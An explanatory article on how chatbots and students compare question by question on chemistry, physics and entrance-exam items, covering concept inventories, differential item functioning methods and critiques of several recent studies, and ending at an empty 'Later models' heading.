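# Where Chatbots Do Better and Worse Than Students on Science and Mathematics Test Questions

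## What does it mean to compare a chatbot with students question by question?

A chatbot is a computer program that answers written messages in ordinary language. The best-known chatbots, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models. Since late 2022, researchers in science education have been giving chatbots the tests that students take. Many early comparisons used only the chatbot's total score to judge whether it would pass the course or beat the class average. Some researchers now compare the answers one question at a time, and they find that a chatbot with a higher total score than the average student can still fail questions that most students get right.

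Question-by-question results can help teachers and students in ways that a total score mostly can't. A teacher who sets a take-home test can see which questions a student could give to a chatbot, and a student who revises with a chatbot can better judge when its answer is likely to be wrong.

### What a chatbot does with a test question

A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Given a test question, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. If the question and its answer appeared in the training text, they can affect these probabilities. Researchers call this contamination, and it is a concern with any test that was public before the model's training ended.

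The first version of ChatGPT accepted only text. Multimodal models also accept images, so a tester can submit a screenshot of an exam page with its diagrams. Many recent models also have a reasoning mode, in which they use more computing power to write out intermediate work before answering. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that governments at the AI Safety Summit initiated, this technique has brought particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science.

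The same model can give different answers to the same question, because the software picks each token partly by chance. A setting called temperature controls how large a part chance plays. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, and at higher values it picks less probable ones more often. Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, asked three chatbots each of 21 physics questions thirty times at a temperature of 0.7. Given identical input each time, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered a question about a pendulum in free fall correctly in 60% of the runs and chose the same wrong answer in the other 40%.

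Setting the temperature to zero does not fully remove the variation in a chatbot's answers. The AI company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, traced the remaining variation to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A provider's server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which changes with traffic, affects the order in which the hardware adds its numbers. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer builds on that token.

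If 60% of students answer a question correctly, that 60% is a share of people, whereas a chatbot's 60% is a share of runs of one system, or of a handful of systems pooled together. Thirty runs of GPT-5.2 are not much like thirty students because they all share the same training, and if the model has a fixed weakness, all thirty can fail together.

### Items, distractors and misconceptions

Test designers call a question, together with any answer options, an item. One item in the Journal of Chemical Education's *Chemical Concepts Inventory* is about an iron nail. Iron combines with oxygen and water from the air to form rust. If the nail rusts completely, does the rust weigh less than the nail did, the same, or more, or is it impossible to predict? The rust weighs more, because all the iron is still there and oxygen has joined it. In a general chemistry course, 47% of the students believed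 that it weighs less, even though they had already taken at least two semesters of chemistry in high school and one in college.

The option "less than the nail it came from" is a distractor, a wrong answer that the test's author wrote to attract people with a particular misconception, in this case roughly that rusting eats metal away. The next item on the test asks for the reason, and one option is that flaky rust weighs less than iron. A student can balance the equation for the reaction correctly and still believe this, so ordinary exam problems often fail to reveal the misconception.

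A test made up of such items is called a concept inventory. Researchers usually build one by collecting students' common wrong answers and using them as distractors. The most famous is the Force Concept Inventory, published in 1992, which has 30 multiple-choice items on Newtonian mechanics with five options each.

An item's difficulty is usually given as the share of a group who answer it correctly, so a high number means an easy item. The number depends on the group. An item that is easy for high-school students can be hard for university students who have forgotten the topic, and it can be hard for a chatbot for reasons other than forgetting.

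### What a total score hides

A 22-item chemistry test shows how much a question's difficulty can differ between students and chatbots. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of high-school students with those of six chatbots, an older and a newer model each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. On average, the students got 71% of the items right and the chatbots 76%, a gap of about one question. The two groups look nearly equal if you see only these totals.

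The item table that Zeinfeld and colleagues published looks quite different. The chatbots lead on 14 items and trail on 8, often by a wide margin:

| Item | Students correct | Chatbots correct | Chatbots' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 48% | 98% | +50 |
| 19 | 37% | 80% | +43 |
| 8 | 97% | 99% | +2 |
| 22 | 66% | 24% | −42 |
| 6 | 92% | 48% | −44 |
| Average of all 22 | 71% | 76% | +5 |

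Item 19, on oxidation and reduction, was the hardest on the test for the students, but the chatbots got it right about four times in five. Item 6, one of a pair that depend on reading pictures and symbols for dissolved substances, was among the easiest for the students, and the chatbots got it wrong more than half the time. Across all 22 items, the two groups differ by an average of 26 points per item, regardless of which group is ahead. Most of this difference disappears in the total score because each group does better on some items.

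A chatbot's pattern of success and failure across kinds of questions is its capability profile. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI capabilities in general as "jagged", meaning that leading systems manage some difficult tasks but fail at simpler ones.

The chatbot column pools six models, whose total scores fall into two groups, one for the older generation and one for the newer. A pooled 48% on item 6 could come from three models that nearly always succeed and three that nearly always fail, or from six that each succeed about half the time. The table doesn't show which, and a newer model may do far better than the column suggests.

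Results for single models are uneven too. In the physics test that Tufino and colleagues ran, Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged 89% against the students' 62%. It answered 16 of the 21 items correctly in all thirty runs and got 3 items right less than half the time. There was no item that all 267 students got right, and there were 7 that fewer than half got right. Some of this contrast is expected, since answers from thirty runs of one model will vary less than answers from 267 people. But a teacher who saw only the 89% average would have little reason to suspect that the model usually got three items wrong.

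### From GPT-3.5 to olympiad medals

The first comparisons tested systems much weaker than today's. In *Could an Artificial-Intelligence agent pass an introductory physics course?*, Kortemeyer (2023) gave ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, the homework, exams and other assessments of a first-year university physics course in January 2023. It scored 18 out of 30 on the Force Concept Inventory, about the level at which a student has just grasped the basics of Newtonian mechanics. Some of its errors were ones that beginners make, such as answering that a pushed object immediately moves in the direction of the push, regardless of its earlier motion. It also made calculation errors in 25 of 51 numerical homework problems, in one case giving 18.43 degrees for an angle of about 32 degrees. Kortemeyer judged that it would narrowly pass the course.

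A few weeks later, West (2023), in *Advances in apparent conceptual physics reasoning in GPT-4*, gave the same inventory to GPT-3.5 and its successor, GPT-4. GPT-3.5 scored 15 out of 30 and GPT-4 scored 28. Among West's own students at the end of a semester of physics, GPT-3.5 would have ranked at the 39th percentile and GPT-4 above the 96th.

Neither model could take images at the time, and 20 of the 30 items refer to a figure, so West described the figures in words. In one item, a ball swings in a circle on a rope that suddenly breaks. West told the models that the ball was moving north at that moment and asked which way it would go. GPT-3.5 correctly explained that the ball would follow the tangent to the circle, but then said the tangent pointed east. GPT-4 answered north. About a third of GPT-3.5's answers varied noticeably when West had it try again, while GPT-4's hardly changed. In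 a companion paper, *AI and the FCI*, West (2023) called GPT-3.5's performance "notably uneven", an early comment on the pattern of results behind the total score.

The broadest survey of that period came from Delft University of Technology. In *Empirical assessment of ChatGPT's answering capabilities in natural science and engineering*, Schulze Balhorn, Weber and colleagues (2024) asked 198 university staff members for three questions each: one that a bachelor's student should find easy, one at master's level and one open research question. They collected answers to all 594 questions from ChatGPT, again using GPT-3.5, and had the staff members grade the answers to their own questions. On a scale from 1 (completely incorrect) to 5 (completely correct), the answers averaged 3.76 at bachelor's level, 3.35 at master's level and 3.43 for the research questions. The graders marked 37 answers as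 completely incorrect, and ChatGPT never replied that it did not know.

The Delft figures are not an adequate measure of what chatbots can do in science, though they are often used as one. No students answered the questions, so the ratings cannot show where a chatbot does better or worse than a student. The graders also knew they were marking ChatGPT. The answers date from the winter of 2022–23, before GPT-4 came out, although the figures were published in February 2024.

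Once models could accept images, testers no longer had to describe every figure in words. Tufino and colleagues review work in which GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 multimodal model, beat the average university student on a standard test of electricity and magnetism but had trouble with items that depend on a picture. Kortemeyer and others then tested the same model on 54 concept inventories in 35 languages and got similar results.

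By 2025, researchers were comparing chatbots with contestants in the science olympiads, where countries enter their best pre-university students. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) report in *ScienceArena* that Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released a month before the 2025 physics and chemistry olympiads, scored just above the gold-medal mark on both theory papers, as graded by former medalists. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored slightly higher than the best human on the physics theory paper. Huang (*Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent*, 2026) built a system around the same model and got full marks on the physics paper in all five attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out after the competition, so contamination may have helped with both of these physics results.

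Models now change faster than journals can publish studies of them. Tufino and colleagues tested a version of Gemini 3 Pro that Google withdrew less than four months after its release, before their paper was published. Any report of what chatbots get wrong therefore has to include the model's name and a date.

### The common account

Zeinfeld and colleagues give a clear version of a fairly standard explanation for these results. They say chatbots do well on questions answered by applying fixed rules and concepts, such as assigning oxidation states or using the conservation of mass. They say chatbots do worse than students when a question depends on reading a picture, on subtle wording, or on a long calculation in which each step depends on the last.

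The account is plausible, and Zeinfeld and colleagues cite earlier work on science and engineering problems that is consistent with it, but their own data give it only limited support. Two chemistry experts read the items that the statistical analysis had singled out, and the published explanation covers eight of them, four that favored the chatbots and four that favored the students. The experts already knew which items had favored the chatbots when they looked for reasons. They did not examine the remaining items, so a question with a difficult picture that chatbots handled well would not have counted against the explanation.

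The olympiad results also seem to conflict with the claim about long calculations. By Huang's count, theory problems at the 2025 physics olympiad average about five pages and five figures each, and their later parts often depend on the earlier ones. Models that earn gold-medal scores on such problems can evidently complete long calculations. The scores are weaker evidence of how well models interpret pictures, because Zhao and colleagues gave them the 2025 problems as text, with the figures described in words.

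## How can one tell that a question is easier for chatbots than for equally able students?

A statistical analysis identified the eight chemistry questions behind the common account, so the account depends on how well that analysis works. The analysis is needed because a raw gap in scores reflects both how good each group is at the subject in general and how well it handles the particular item. On item 17, the chatbots were right 98% of the time and the students 48%, so the item was easier for the chatbots, but the gap alone doesn't show how much of the difference is specific to that item. Similarly, if university students and high-school students take the same chemistry test, the university students will probably lead on nearly every item simply because they know more chemistry.

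Comparing chatbots with students who do equally well on the rest of the test is more informative. If the chatbots still do better on an item, something other than general skill makes that item easier for them. Test designers call such a difference differential item functioning, or DIF, and mostly look for it to find unfair questions. Zeinfeld and colleagues give the example of a mathematics item that requires advanced reading, which can put second-language learners at a disadvantage against native speakers who are just as good at mathematics. As far as they know, they were the first to use DIF on chatbots' test answers.

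### Matching by ability

In a DIF analysis, the analyst studies one item at a time. Here the students are the reference group, or baseline, and the chatbots are the focal group. The analyst measures each test taker's ability by the rest score, which is the number of correct answers on all the other items, so that the measure doesn't depend on the item under study. A student who got 15 of 22 items right, including item 6, has a rest score of 14 for item 6.

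The analyst then sorts everyone into bands by rest score and counts each group's right and wrong answers within each band. The most common way to combine the bands is the Mantel-Haenszel test. Mantel and Haenszel introduced it in medical statistics in 1959, and *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026) credits Holland and Thayer with using it for DIF in 1988.

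Here is an invented item with two ability bands:

| Ability band | Students right (A) | Students wrong (B) | Chatbot runs right (C) | Chatbot runs wrong (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 | 70 | 6 | 4 |
| High | 70 | 30 | 9 | 1 |

The test works with odds, the number of right answers for every wrong one. If N is the total number of answers in a band, the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio is

α = Σ(A × D / N) ÷ Σ(B × C / N)

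where Σ means adding up over the bands. In the low band, A × D is 30 × 4 = 120 and B × C is 70 × 6 = 420. In the high band the products are 70 × 1 = 70 and 30 × 9 = 270. Both bands contain 110 answers, so N cancels, and the ratio is 190/690, or 0.275.

An odds ratio of 1 means that chatbots and equally able students have the same odds of answering correctly. The question is easier for the chatbots if the ratio is below 1 and easier for the students if it is above 1. A ratio of 0.275 means that the chatbots' odds are about 3.6 times those of equally able students.

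Matching can also make a gap disappear. Suppose the students' results stay the same, but 10 of 100 chatbot runs are in the low band and 90 are in the high band. The chatbots answer correctly in 3 of the low-band runs and 63 of the high-band runs, so they get 66% right overall, compared with 50% for the students. But both groups get 30% right in the low band and 70% in the high band, so the odds ratio is exactly 1. The chatbots' 16-point lead comes entirely from their doing better on the rest of the test.

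Zeinfeld and colleagues call an effect negligible if one group's odds are less than 1.5 times the other's, moderate from 1.5 to 2 times, and large at 2 times or more. The invented item is well into the large range. Many other studies report −2.35 times the natural logarithm of α, which is positive when the item favors the focal group. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) gives 1.5 as the minimum for a large effect on this scale, and the invented item comes to about 3.0. At 1.5, if one group has a 50% chance of answering correctly, equally able members of the other group have a chance of about 65% if the item favors them, or about 35% if it favors the first group.

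### The regression version

Bands are crude, because people at the top and bottom of the same band can differ a good deal. Logistic regression avoids them by using the rest score itself. It models the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer:

log-odds = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃(R × G)

R is the test taker's rest score, and G is 0 for a student and 1 for a chatbot run. β₁ measures how much each additional point on the rest of the test raises the log-odds. The last two terms are zero for a student, so the chatbots' advantage over students with the same rest score is β₂ + β₃R.

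If the interaction coefficient β₃ is zero, the advantage is β₂ at every level of ability, which is called uniform DIF. The invented item comes close to this because the chatbots' odds are 3.5 times the students' in the low band and about 3.9 times in the high band. Its β₂ would be around 1.3.

If β₃ isn't zero, the chatbots' advantage changes with ability and can reverse. With β₂ = −2 and β₃ = 0.2, for example, the advantage is −1 at a rest score of 5, zero at 10 and +1 at 15. Chatbots would do worse than equally able students at low rest scores and better at high ones. The Mantel-Haenszel ratio can fail to detect an item like this, because the opposite differences in the low and high score bands partly cancel out.

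To decide whether an item shows DIF, Zeinfeld and colleagues fitted the model three times, first with ability alone, then with the group term added, and then with the interaction added as well. They flagged the item if either addition was statistically significant at the 5% level and the full model's McFadden's R², a measure of fit, was at least 0.035 higher than that of the model with ability alone. With many answers, a tiny difference can be statistically significant, so the second requirement excludes differences too small to matter.

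### Two tests and six chatbots

Zeinfeld and colleagues applied both methods to two tests that contain figures and formulas. One was the 22-item chemistry test, which 931 high-school students took as practice for their school-leaving exam. The other was the 40-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam, which more than 4,800 people took.

The chatbots were GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro from Google, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. Each took each test 20 times in separate sessions, for a total of 120 answer sheets per test. The researchers attached the whole test as a PDF each time and asked for a list of final answers. Skipped items counted as wrong. For the analysis, the researchers reduced the larger group by sampling, so that there was about one chatbot answer sheet for every ten students, and removed students whose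 ability was outside the chatbots' range.

They published these lists of items, with the two longest shortened here:

| Test | Method | Labeled as favoring chatbots | Labeled as favoring students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Mantel-Haenszel | 5–7, 11, 14, 15, 21, 22 | 1–3, 12, 13, 16–19 |
| Chemistry | Regression | 12, 16, 17, 19 | 5–7, 14, 15, 22 |
| Entrance exam | Mantel-Haenszel | 16, 21, 25, 31 and 11 others | 11, 13–15, 34, 40 and 8 others |
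| Entrance exam | Regression | 11, 13–15, 34, 40 | 16, 21, 25, 31 |

Mantel-Haenszel flagged 17 of the 22 chemistry items and 29 of the 40 entrance exam items. Regression flagged 10 on each test, all of which Mantel-Haenszel also flagged. But the two methods give opposite results about which group is favored on all 20 of these items. Chemistry item 17, for instance, favors the chatbots according to regression and the students according to Mantel-Haenszel.

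Such a complete disagreement between the methods seems unlikely to be real, but Zeinfeld and colleagues treat it as considerable, and it is one of their reasons for testing which method to trust.

The raw chemistry scores are consistent with the regression on all ten of its items. The eight chemistry items that supposedly favor the chatbots under Mantel-Haenszel are exactly the eight on which the chatbots scored lower than the students.

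Matching by ability can reverse a raw gap, but it could hardly do so here, because the two groups have similar average scores and some of the gaps are very wide. Only 8% of the students got item 6 wrong. Even if all of them were in the lowest of four equal ability bands, about two thirds of that band would have answered correctly, compared with 48% of the chatbot runs overall. The chatbots therefore can't have beaten equally able students on this item, unless the trimming removed a large part of the class.

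A sign was probably reversed somewhere in the Mantel-Haenszel calculation. Zeinfeld and colleagues state the standard rule, that ratios below 1 favor the chatbots, so the error may have occurred when they ran the software, for instance if they entered the students as the focal group. This is an inference from the published tables, and rerunning the code would settle it. If it is right, the two methods agree on which group each of the 20 items favors. It would also weaken one of the paper's main observations, that DIF analysis can show a chatbot advantage on items where students have the higher raw score, because the paper's examples are items 6 and 7.

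### The placebo test

To see how often each method flags items wrongly, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with 60 randomly chosen students and ran the analysis again. They did this 50 times for each test. Because both groups were now students from the same population, any flagged item was a false alarm.

The researchers concluded that Mantel-Haenszel was too noisy to use alone and that regression was much more stable. The entrance exam results support this conclusion: regression raised no false alarms in 2,000 checks (40 items in 50 datasets), while Mantel-Haenszel raised 67. On the chemistry test, however, regression raised more false alarms (between 31 and 40 in 1,100 checks) than Mantel-Haenszel (28). Regression's false alarms were just more concentrated, mostly on items 5, 9 and 10.

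The verdict on Mantel-Haenszel also seems harsh. A 5% significance level allows false alarms in about 5% of checks, and the method stayed below that on both tests. At the rates in the placebo test, chance would account for fewer than one of the 17 chemistry items it flagged and one or two of the 29 entrance exam items.

Items 5, 9 and 10 have low item-total correlations (0.11, 0.08 and 0.04), meaning that success on them goes only weakly with success on the rest of the test. More than nine in ten students got each of them right, so there are few wrong answers to analyze. Zeinfeld and colleagues therefore recommend using regression only on items with a correlation of at least 0.20, a common minimum in test design. This removes item 5 from the chemistry list. The cut-off is sensible, but they adopted it after seeing which items caused problems, and they couldn't test it on the entrance exam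 because regression produced no false alarms there.

Checking many items at once produces more false alarms. Even a rule with a 5% false-alarm rate will wrongly flag about two items on a 40-item test. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), which uses Mantel-Haenszel to compare groups of AI models on a safety benchmark, sets a stricter cut-off. It simulates 5,000 sets of answers without any DIF and records the largest effect on any item in each set. The cut-off is the value that this largest effect exceeds in only 5% of the simulations.

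### How far to trust the flagged items

The placebo test misses what may be the most serious problem, which is that the significance tests treat every answer sheet as independent even though repeated runs of one chatbot share its weaknesses. Suppose six students were picked at random and each one's answers were photocopied 20 times. On an item that half of all students get right, there is a 22% chance that at least five of the six would agree, and the 120 sheets would then show a success rate of at least 83% or at most 17%. The analysis would find a highly significant difference between the photocopies and the class. The real problem is milder because chatbot runs vary more than photocopies do, but the placebo groups couldn't reveal it because they consisted of 60 different people. The results are good evidence about these six chatbots on these tests but much weaker evidence about chatbots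 in general.

Pooling old and new models makes the interaction term hard to interpret. Because the scores split by generation, comparing weak and strong chatbots largely means comparing old and new ones. Regression marked chemistry items 12, 14 and 22 as non-uniform, meaning that the chatbots' advantage or disadvantage changes with ability. The newer models may simply have learned to handle something that the older ones couldn't. Zeinfeld and colleagues say they also validated their method on the older models alone, but they didn't publish separate item lists for the two generations. Separate lists would have been more useful to a teacher than the pooled ones.

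The idea of "equally able" is also a problem, because DIF methods assume that a single scale of ability fits everyone reasonably well. Suppose a chatbot is excellent at chemistry but can't read diagrams. The diagram items lower its rest score, so the analysis matches it with weaker students, and it then looks unusually good on the other items. Some items could therefore appear to favor chatbots only because chatbots do badly elsewhere on the test. Zeinfeld and colleagues acknowledge that their tests mix different kinds of tasks and that this may account for some of the effects. *Do great minds think alike?* (2024), a comparison of people and AI systems on question answering, gives each participant a separate skill value for each of several dimensions rather than a single ability score. This fits the uneven results of chatbots better, but it requires more data than a 22-item test can provide.

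The lists may also be incomplete. Every chatbot run in the published table got chemistry item 20 right, compared with 55% of the students. This is the third-largest chatbot lead on the test, yet neither method flagged the item, possibly because the chatbots' score was perfect. With no wrong answers, the chatbots' odds of a right answer are infinite, the Mantel-Haenszel ratio is zero and has no logarithm, and the regression has no finite estimate for β₂. Software often fails on such items or drops them, and may have done so here.

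To explain the flagged items, the two chemistry experts first worked separately and then discussed their differences until they agreed, which is good practice. But they already knew which group each item favored, and their published analysis doesn't mention item 22, where the chatbots trailed by 42 points. A stronger design would give the experts a mixture of flagged and unflagged items without labels and ask them to predict which ones chatbots would fail. No experts analyzed the entrance exam items, so the explanation is based on chemistry alone.

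Zeinfeld and colleagues softened their claims between versions. Their March 2026 preprint, *Assessment Design in the AI Era*, says the analyses "provide a robust framework" for understanding where chatbots and people differ. The version published in June says the analyses "may provide a theory-grounded framework".

### Starting from the features of the questions

In a DIF analysis, researchers first compare the answers and then look for explanations. They can instead begin by recording the features of every question, such as whether it has a picture or takes several steps, and then test whether those features predict the chatbots' success. A picture question that chatbots answer easily then counts against the idea that pictures are hard for them.

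Yacobson, Schleifer, Bar-Dov and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Benchmarking AI on Standard Chemistry Exams*, using 120 multiple-choice questions in Hebrew from Israel's national school-leaving chemistry exam. They gave the questions to three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and compared the results with those of more than 139,000 students. All three models did significantly worse than the students. In a regression analysis, visual elements and multi-step reasoning both lowered the models' performance. Chemistry education experts then examined the questions on which the models did worst.

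Suppose, for example, that chatbots answer 80% of text-only questions and 60% of picture questions correctly. Their odds of a correct answer fall from 4 to 1.5, so the coefficient for pictures in such a regression is the natural logarithm of 1.5/4, or about −0.98. If the regression includes several features, each coefficient estimates the effect of one with the others held fixed. This matters because picture questions may also tend to take more steps.

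Showing that pictures are harder for chatbots than for students requires comparing the two groups' coefficients. A negative coefficient for chatbots is not enough, since students may find those questions harder too. If the students' success rate falls from 75% to 70%, their coefficient is about −0.25, and the difference between the two coefficients is −0.73. Similarly, multi-step questions may be hard for chatbots without being a particular weakness of theirs, since long calculations are hard for most people.

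*Challenges for AI in Multimodal STEM Assessments* (2025) compared chatbots with students on university-level questions with images. On average, the models did slightly worse than the students. The students' accuracy varied with the subject, while the models' accuracy depended on features of the question and the image. This suggests that what makes a question hard for chatbots is partly different from what makes it hard for students.

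Yacobson and colleagues' findings about pictures and long procedures match those of the DIF study, but they are not a fully independent confirmation. Four of the six people who wrote the DIF paper also worked on the Hebrew exam, both studies used chemistry questions for Israeli high-school students, and the three models Yacobson and colleagues tested are the older half of the DIF study's six. Their larger set of questions and very large number of students make the findings more reliable for those three models, but can't show whether the same features are still difficult for later ones.

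### Telling whole answer sheets apart

A related group of methods, used mainly to detect cheating, can be used to check whether a complete answer sheet looks like a student's. These methods test whether the pattern of a chatbot's mistakes would be unusual for a student, but they don't explain what makes an item hard for a chatbot.

Many of them build on the Rasch model, in which the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the test taker's ability and the item's difficulty:

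P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

When a student's ability equals an item's difficulty, the student has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Under the model, a weak student should get mainly the easy items right, and a strong student should get most of the hard ones right as well. Someone who misses easy items and solves hard ones fits the model badly.

In *Identifying Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Use on Multiple-Choice, General Chemistry Exams*, Sorenson and Hanson (2024) tested whether statistics could distinguish ChatGPT from students on 20 university chemistry exams. They put nearly 1,000 questions to ChatGPT and compared its answers with students' answers from five semesters, according to *Statistical analysis can detect when ChatGPT is used to cheat* (2024), a Florida State University news release. ChatGPT always got certain questions right and others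 wrong, but its total score looked like an ordinary student's, and simple Rasch statistics didn't distinguish it well either. It stood out much more clearly after Sorenson and Hanson fixed the ability scale using questions with high success rates and refitted the model.

According to the paper's abstract, the rate of false accusations was below 10% on most of the exams when the threshold was strict enough to catch every ChatGPT sheet. In a course with 300 honest students, a rate just under 10% would mean nearly 30 false accusations. Hanson gives a lower rate, "almost zero", in the news release. The ChatGPT version was GPT-3.5, which is now very old.

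Strugatski and Alexandron (2024), in *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses*, used newer models and a simpler measure. They ranked the items by difficulty and counted the pairs in which a test taker got the easier item wrong and the harder one right. On a five-item test, a test taker who gets only the three easiest items right has a count of zero. One who gets only the three hardest right has a count of six, because each of the three correct answers forms a pair with each of the two easier items missed.

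They ran GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 20 times each on the same chemistry test that the DIF study later used, and on 20 items from a university entrance exam. When chatbot answer sheets made up 5% of the total, all three models had significantly more unusual patterns than the students, on this count and on three related measures. GPT-4o was the most distinctive on the chemistry test and Gemini on the entrance exam, which is another reason to be wary of pooling results from several models.

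The method works less well as cheating becomes more common, because the chatbots' answers start to affect which patterns look normal. When chatbot sheets made up 25% of the total, most of the differences were no longer significant. Strugatski and Alexandron reached that share by cutting the number of students from 380 to 60 while keeping 20 chatbot sheets, so part of the decline is probably due to the smaller sample, which makes any difference harder to detect. Even when cheating is rare, an unusual answer sheet isn't proof of cheating, since a learning disability can produce one too.

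## On which questions do chatbots do better than students?

Only four chemistry items support the chatbots' side of the common account. They are the items that favored the chatbots in the regression by Zeinfeld and colleagues:

| Item | Subject | Students correct | Chatbots correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | What happens when table salt dissolves | 56% | 86% |
| 16 | Concentration of a solution through several steps | 43% | 92% |
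| 17 | Conservation of mass when a metal reacts | 48% | 98% |
| 19 | Oxidation states | 37% | 80% |

### The four chemistry items

Item 12 is about sodium chloride, or table salt. The solid is a lattice of charged particles, sodium ions (Na⁺) and chloride ions (Cl⁻), and water only separates them. Many students think the solid consists of neutral atoms, so they have to suppose that dissolving breaks the atoms up or turns them into something else.

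Item 17 depends on the law that total mass stays the same in a reaction. A metal reacts, and the test taker has to judge the change in mass for the whole experiment. The mistake is to consider only the metal. If magnesium burns in a sealed flask, for example, the solid gets heavier because it takes up oxygen, but the gas loses the same mass, so the flask and its contents weigh the same as before. Students who think a rusted nail must weigh less get the same law wrong because they forget the oxygen.

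In item 16, a solution goes through several steps, and the test taker has to keep track of its volume, its concentration and the amount of dissolved substance, measured in moles. Suppose you have 200 ml of a solution with 0.6 moles per liter, which contains 0.12 moles. Pouring half away leaves 0.06 moles in 100 ml, so the concentration is still 0.6 moles per liter. Adding water up to 300 ml lowers it to 0.2. Students may have mistakenly halved the concentration when half the solution was poured away, but this is a guess, since the published analysis describes only what the chatbots got right.

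Item 19 is about reactions in which electrons move from one substance to another. Chemists keep track of the electrons by giving each atom an oxidation state according to fixed rules. When zinc metal reacts with copper ions, each zinc atom gives up two electrons and goes from 0 to +2, while copper goes from +2 to 0. Zinc is oxidized, which makes it the reducing agent, and the copper ions are reduced, which makes them the oxidizing agent. These names are easy to mix up, but the analysis doesn't identify a student error on this item either. The two chemistry experts who read the items thought the multiple-choice format helped the chatbots.

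The experts also describe how the chatbots reasoned, but this is conjecture based on correct answers. The researchers had asked the chatbots only for a list of final answers, and the experts worked from the test and a table of the flagged items. On item 16, for instance, the experts say the chatbots kept track of moles, volume and concentration from stage to stage.

All four items are among the seven that students found hardest, and the chatbots outscored the students on all of the eight hardest. Across all 22 items, though, the correlation between the two groups' success rates is about −0.07, so an item's difficulty for students barely predicts its difficulty for these chatbots. When two sets of scores are unrelated, the chatbots' widest leads will fall on items that students do badly on, because a 40-point lead is impossible on an item that 90% of students get right. These leads therefore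 don't show that chatbots are especially good at hard questions, and explaining them is largely a matter of explaining why students fail these four items.

### Cognitive demand in the NAEP study

Students sometimes fail a question because it asks them to handle too much at once. *Can Generative AI and ChatGPT Outperform Humans on Cognitive-demanding Problem-Solving Tasks* (Zhai, Nyaaba and Ma, 2024) tested whether such questions are also harder for chatbots, using 54 science tasks from the 2019 National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests large samples of US students in grades 4, 8 and 12. The chatbots were ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, and GPT-4. Both are long out of date, so the results are now only of historical interest, but the design is still useful because the researchers rated the questions on a scale they had defined beforehand.

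Three science education specialists gave each task two ratings. The first was for how independently the student has to work, with 1 for reciting something memorized, 2 for following a script, 3 for working with some guidance, and 4 for "doing science". The second was for how many of three strands the task combines: scientific content, scientific practices, and ideas that cut across fields, such as cause and effect. The two ratings were multiplied to give the task's cognitive demand, which ranged from 2 to 12.

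The coding is less reliable than the reported agreement between raters suggests. Zhai and colleagues report almost perfect agreement (0.978 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but judging by the degrees of freedom in their table, this figure comes from just six tasks. The raters then divided the tasks among themselves. The paper's worked example, about plucking a rubber band to make a sound, is scored 4 and 2, for a demand of 8, but no task in the published list has a demand of 8.

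For the comparison with students, the researchers dropped tasks that required looking at images or simulations, which left 47 tasks. NAEP doesn't release individual students' answers, so they estimated the chatbot's rank on each task from the share of students, *a*, who got it right. If the chatbot was right, they placed it in the middle of the successful students, ahead of 1 − *a*/2 of the whole group. If it was wrong, they placed it in the middle of the unsuccessful students, ahead of (1 − *a*)/2 of the group. On a task that 86% of students got right, a correct answer puts the chatbot ahead of 57% of them and a wrong one ahead of 7%.

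ChatGPT's median placement was 83% in grade 4, 70% in grade 8 and 81% in grade 12. GPT-4's medians were 74%, 71% and 81%. Zhai and colleagues concluded that both usually beat most students.

The median is a poor choice here, because a correct answer always gives a placement above 50%. If 70% of students got each task right, a chatbot that got 55% of the tasks right would do worse than the average student but still have a median placement of 65%. The mean would have avoided this, because it equals ½ + (*p* − *s*)/2, where *p* is the chatbot's share of correct answers and *s* is the students' average. The conclusion probably still holds, because the medians are so high. Half of ChatGPT's grade 4 placements were at least 83%, which requires a correct answer on a task that at most 34% of students got right.

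The researchers measured the effect of demand with Kendall's tau, a correlation based on rank order. For students, they correlated demand with the average ability of those who answered correctly, so a positive number means that more demanding tasks tended to require more able students. For chatbots, they correlated demand with scores, so a negative number means that scores tended to fall as demand rose.

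| Grade | Students' required ability | ChatGPT's score | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.51 | −0.68 | −0.60 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.00 | −0.42 |
| 12 | 0.51 | −0.16 | −0.25 |

All three student correlations are statistically significant, but the chatbots' are significant only in grade 4. Zhai and colleagues took this to mean that demand doesn't affect chatbots on the higher-grade tasks, and suspected that the grade 4 result came from the small number of tasks.

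The data fit about as well with the view that demanding tasks lower the chatbots' scores. With around 16 tasks per grade, a test can easily miss a real effect, and GPT-4's correlation is negative in every grade. The small samples are at least as much a reason to doubt the two null results as the one significant result. The study does show that two early chatbots did well against American schoolchildren on tasks without pictures.

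### Later models

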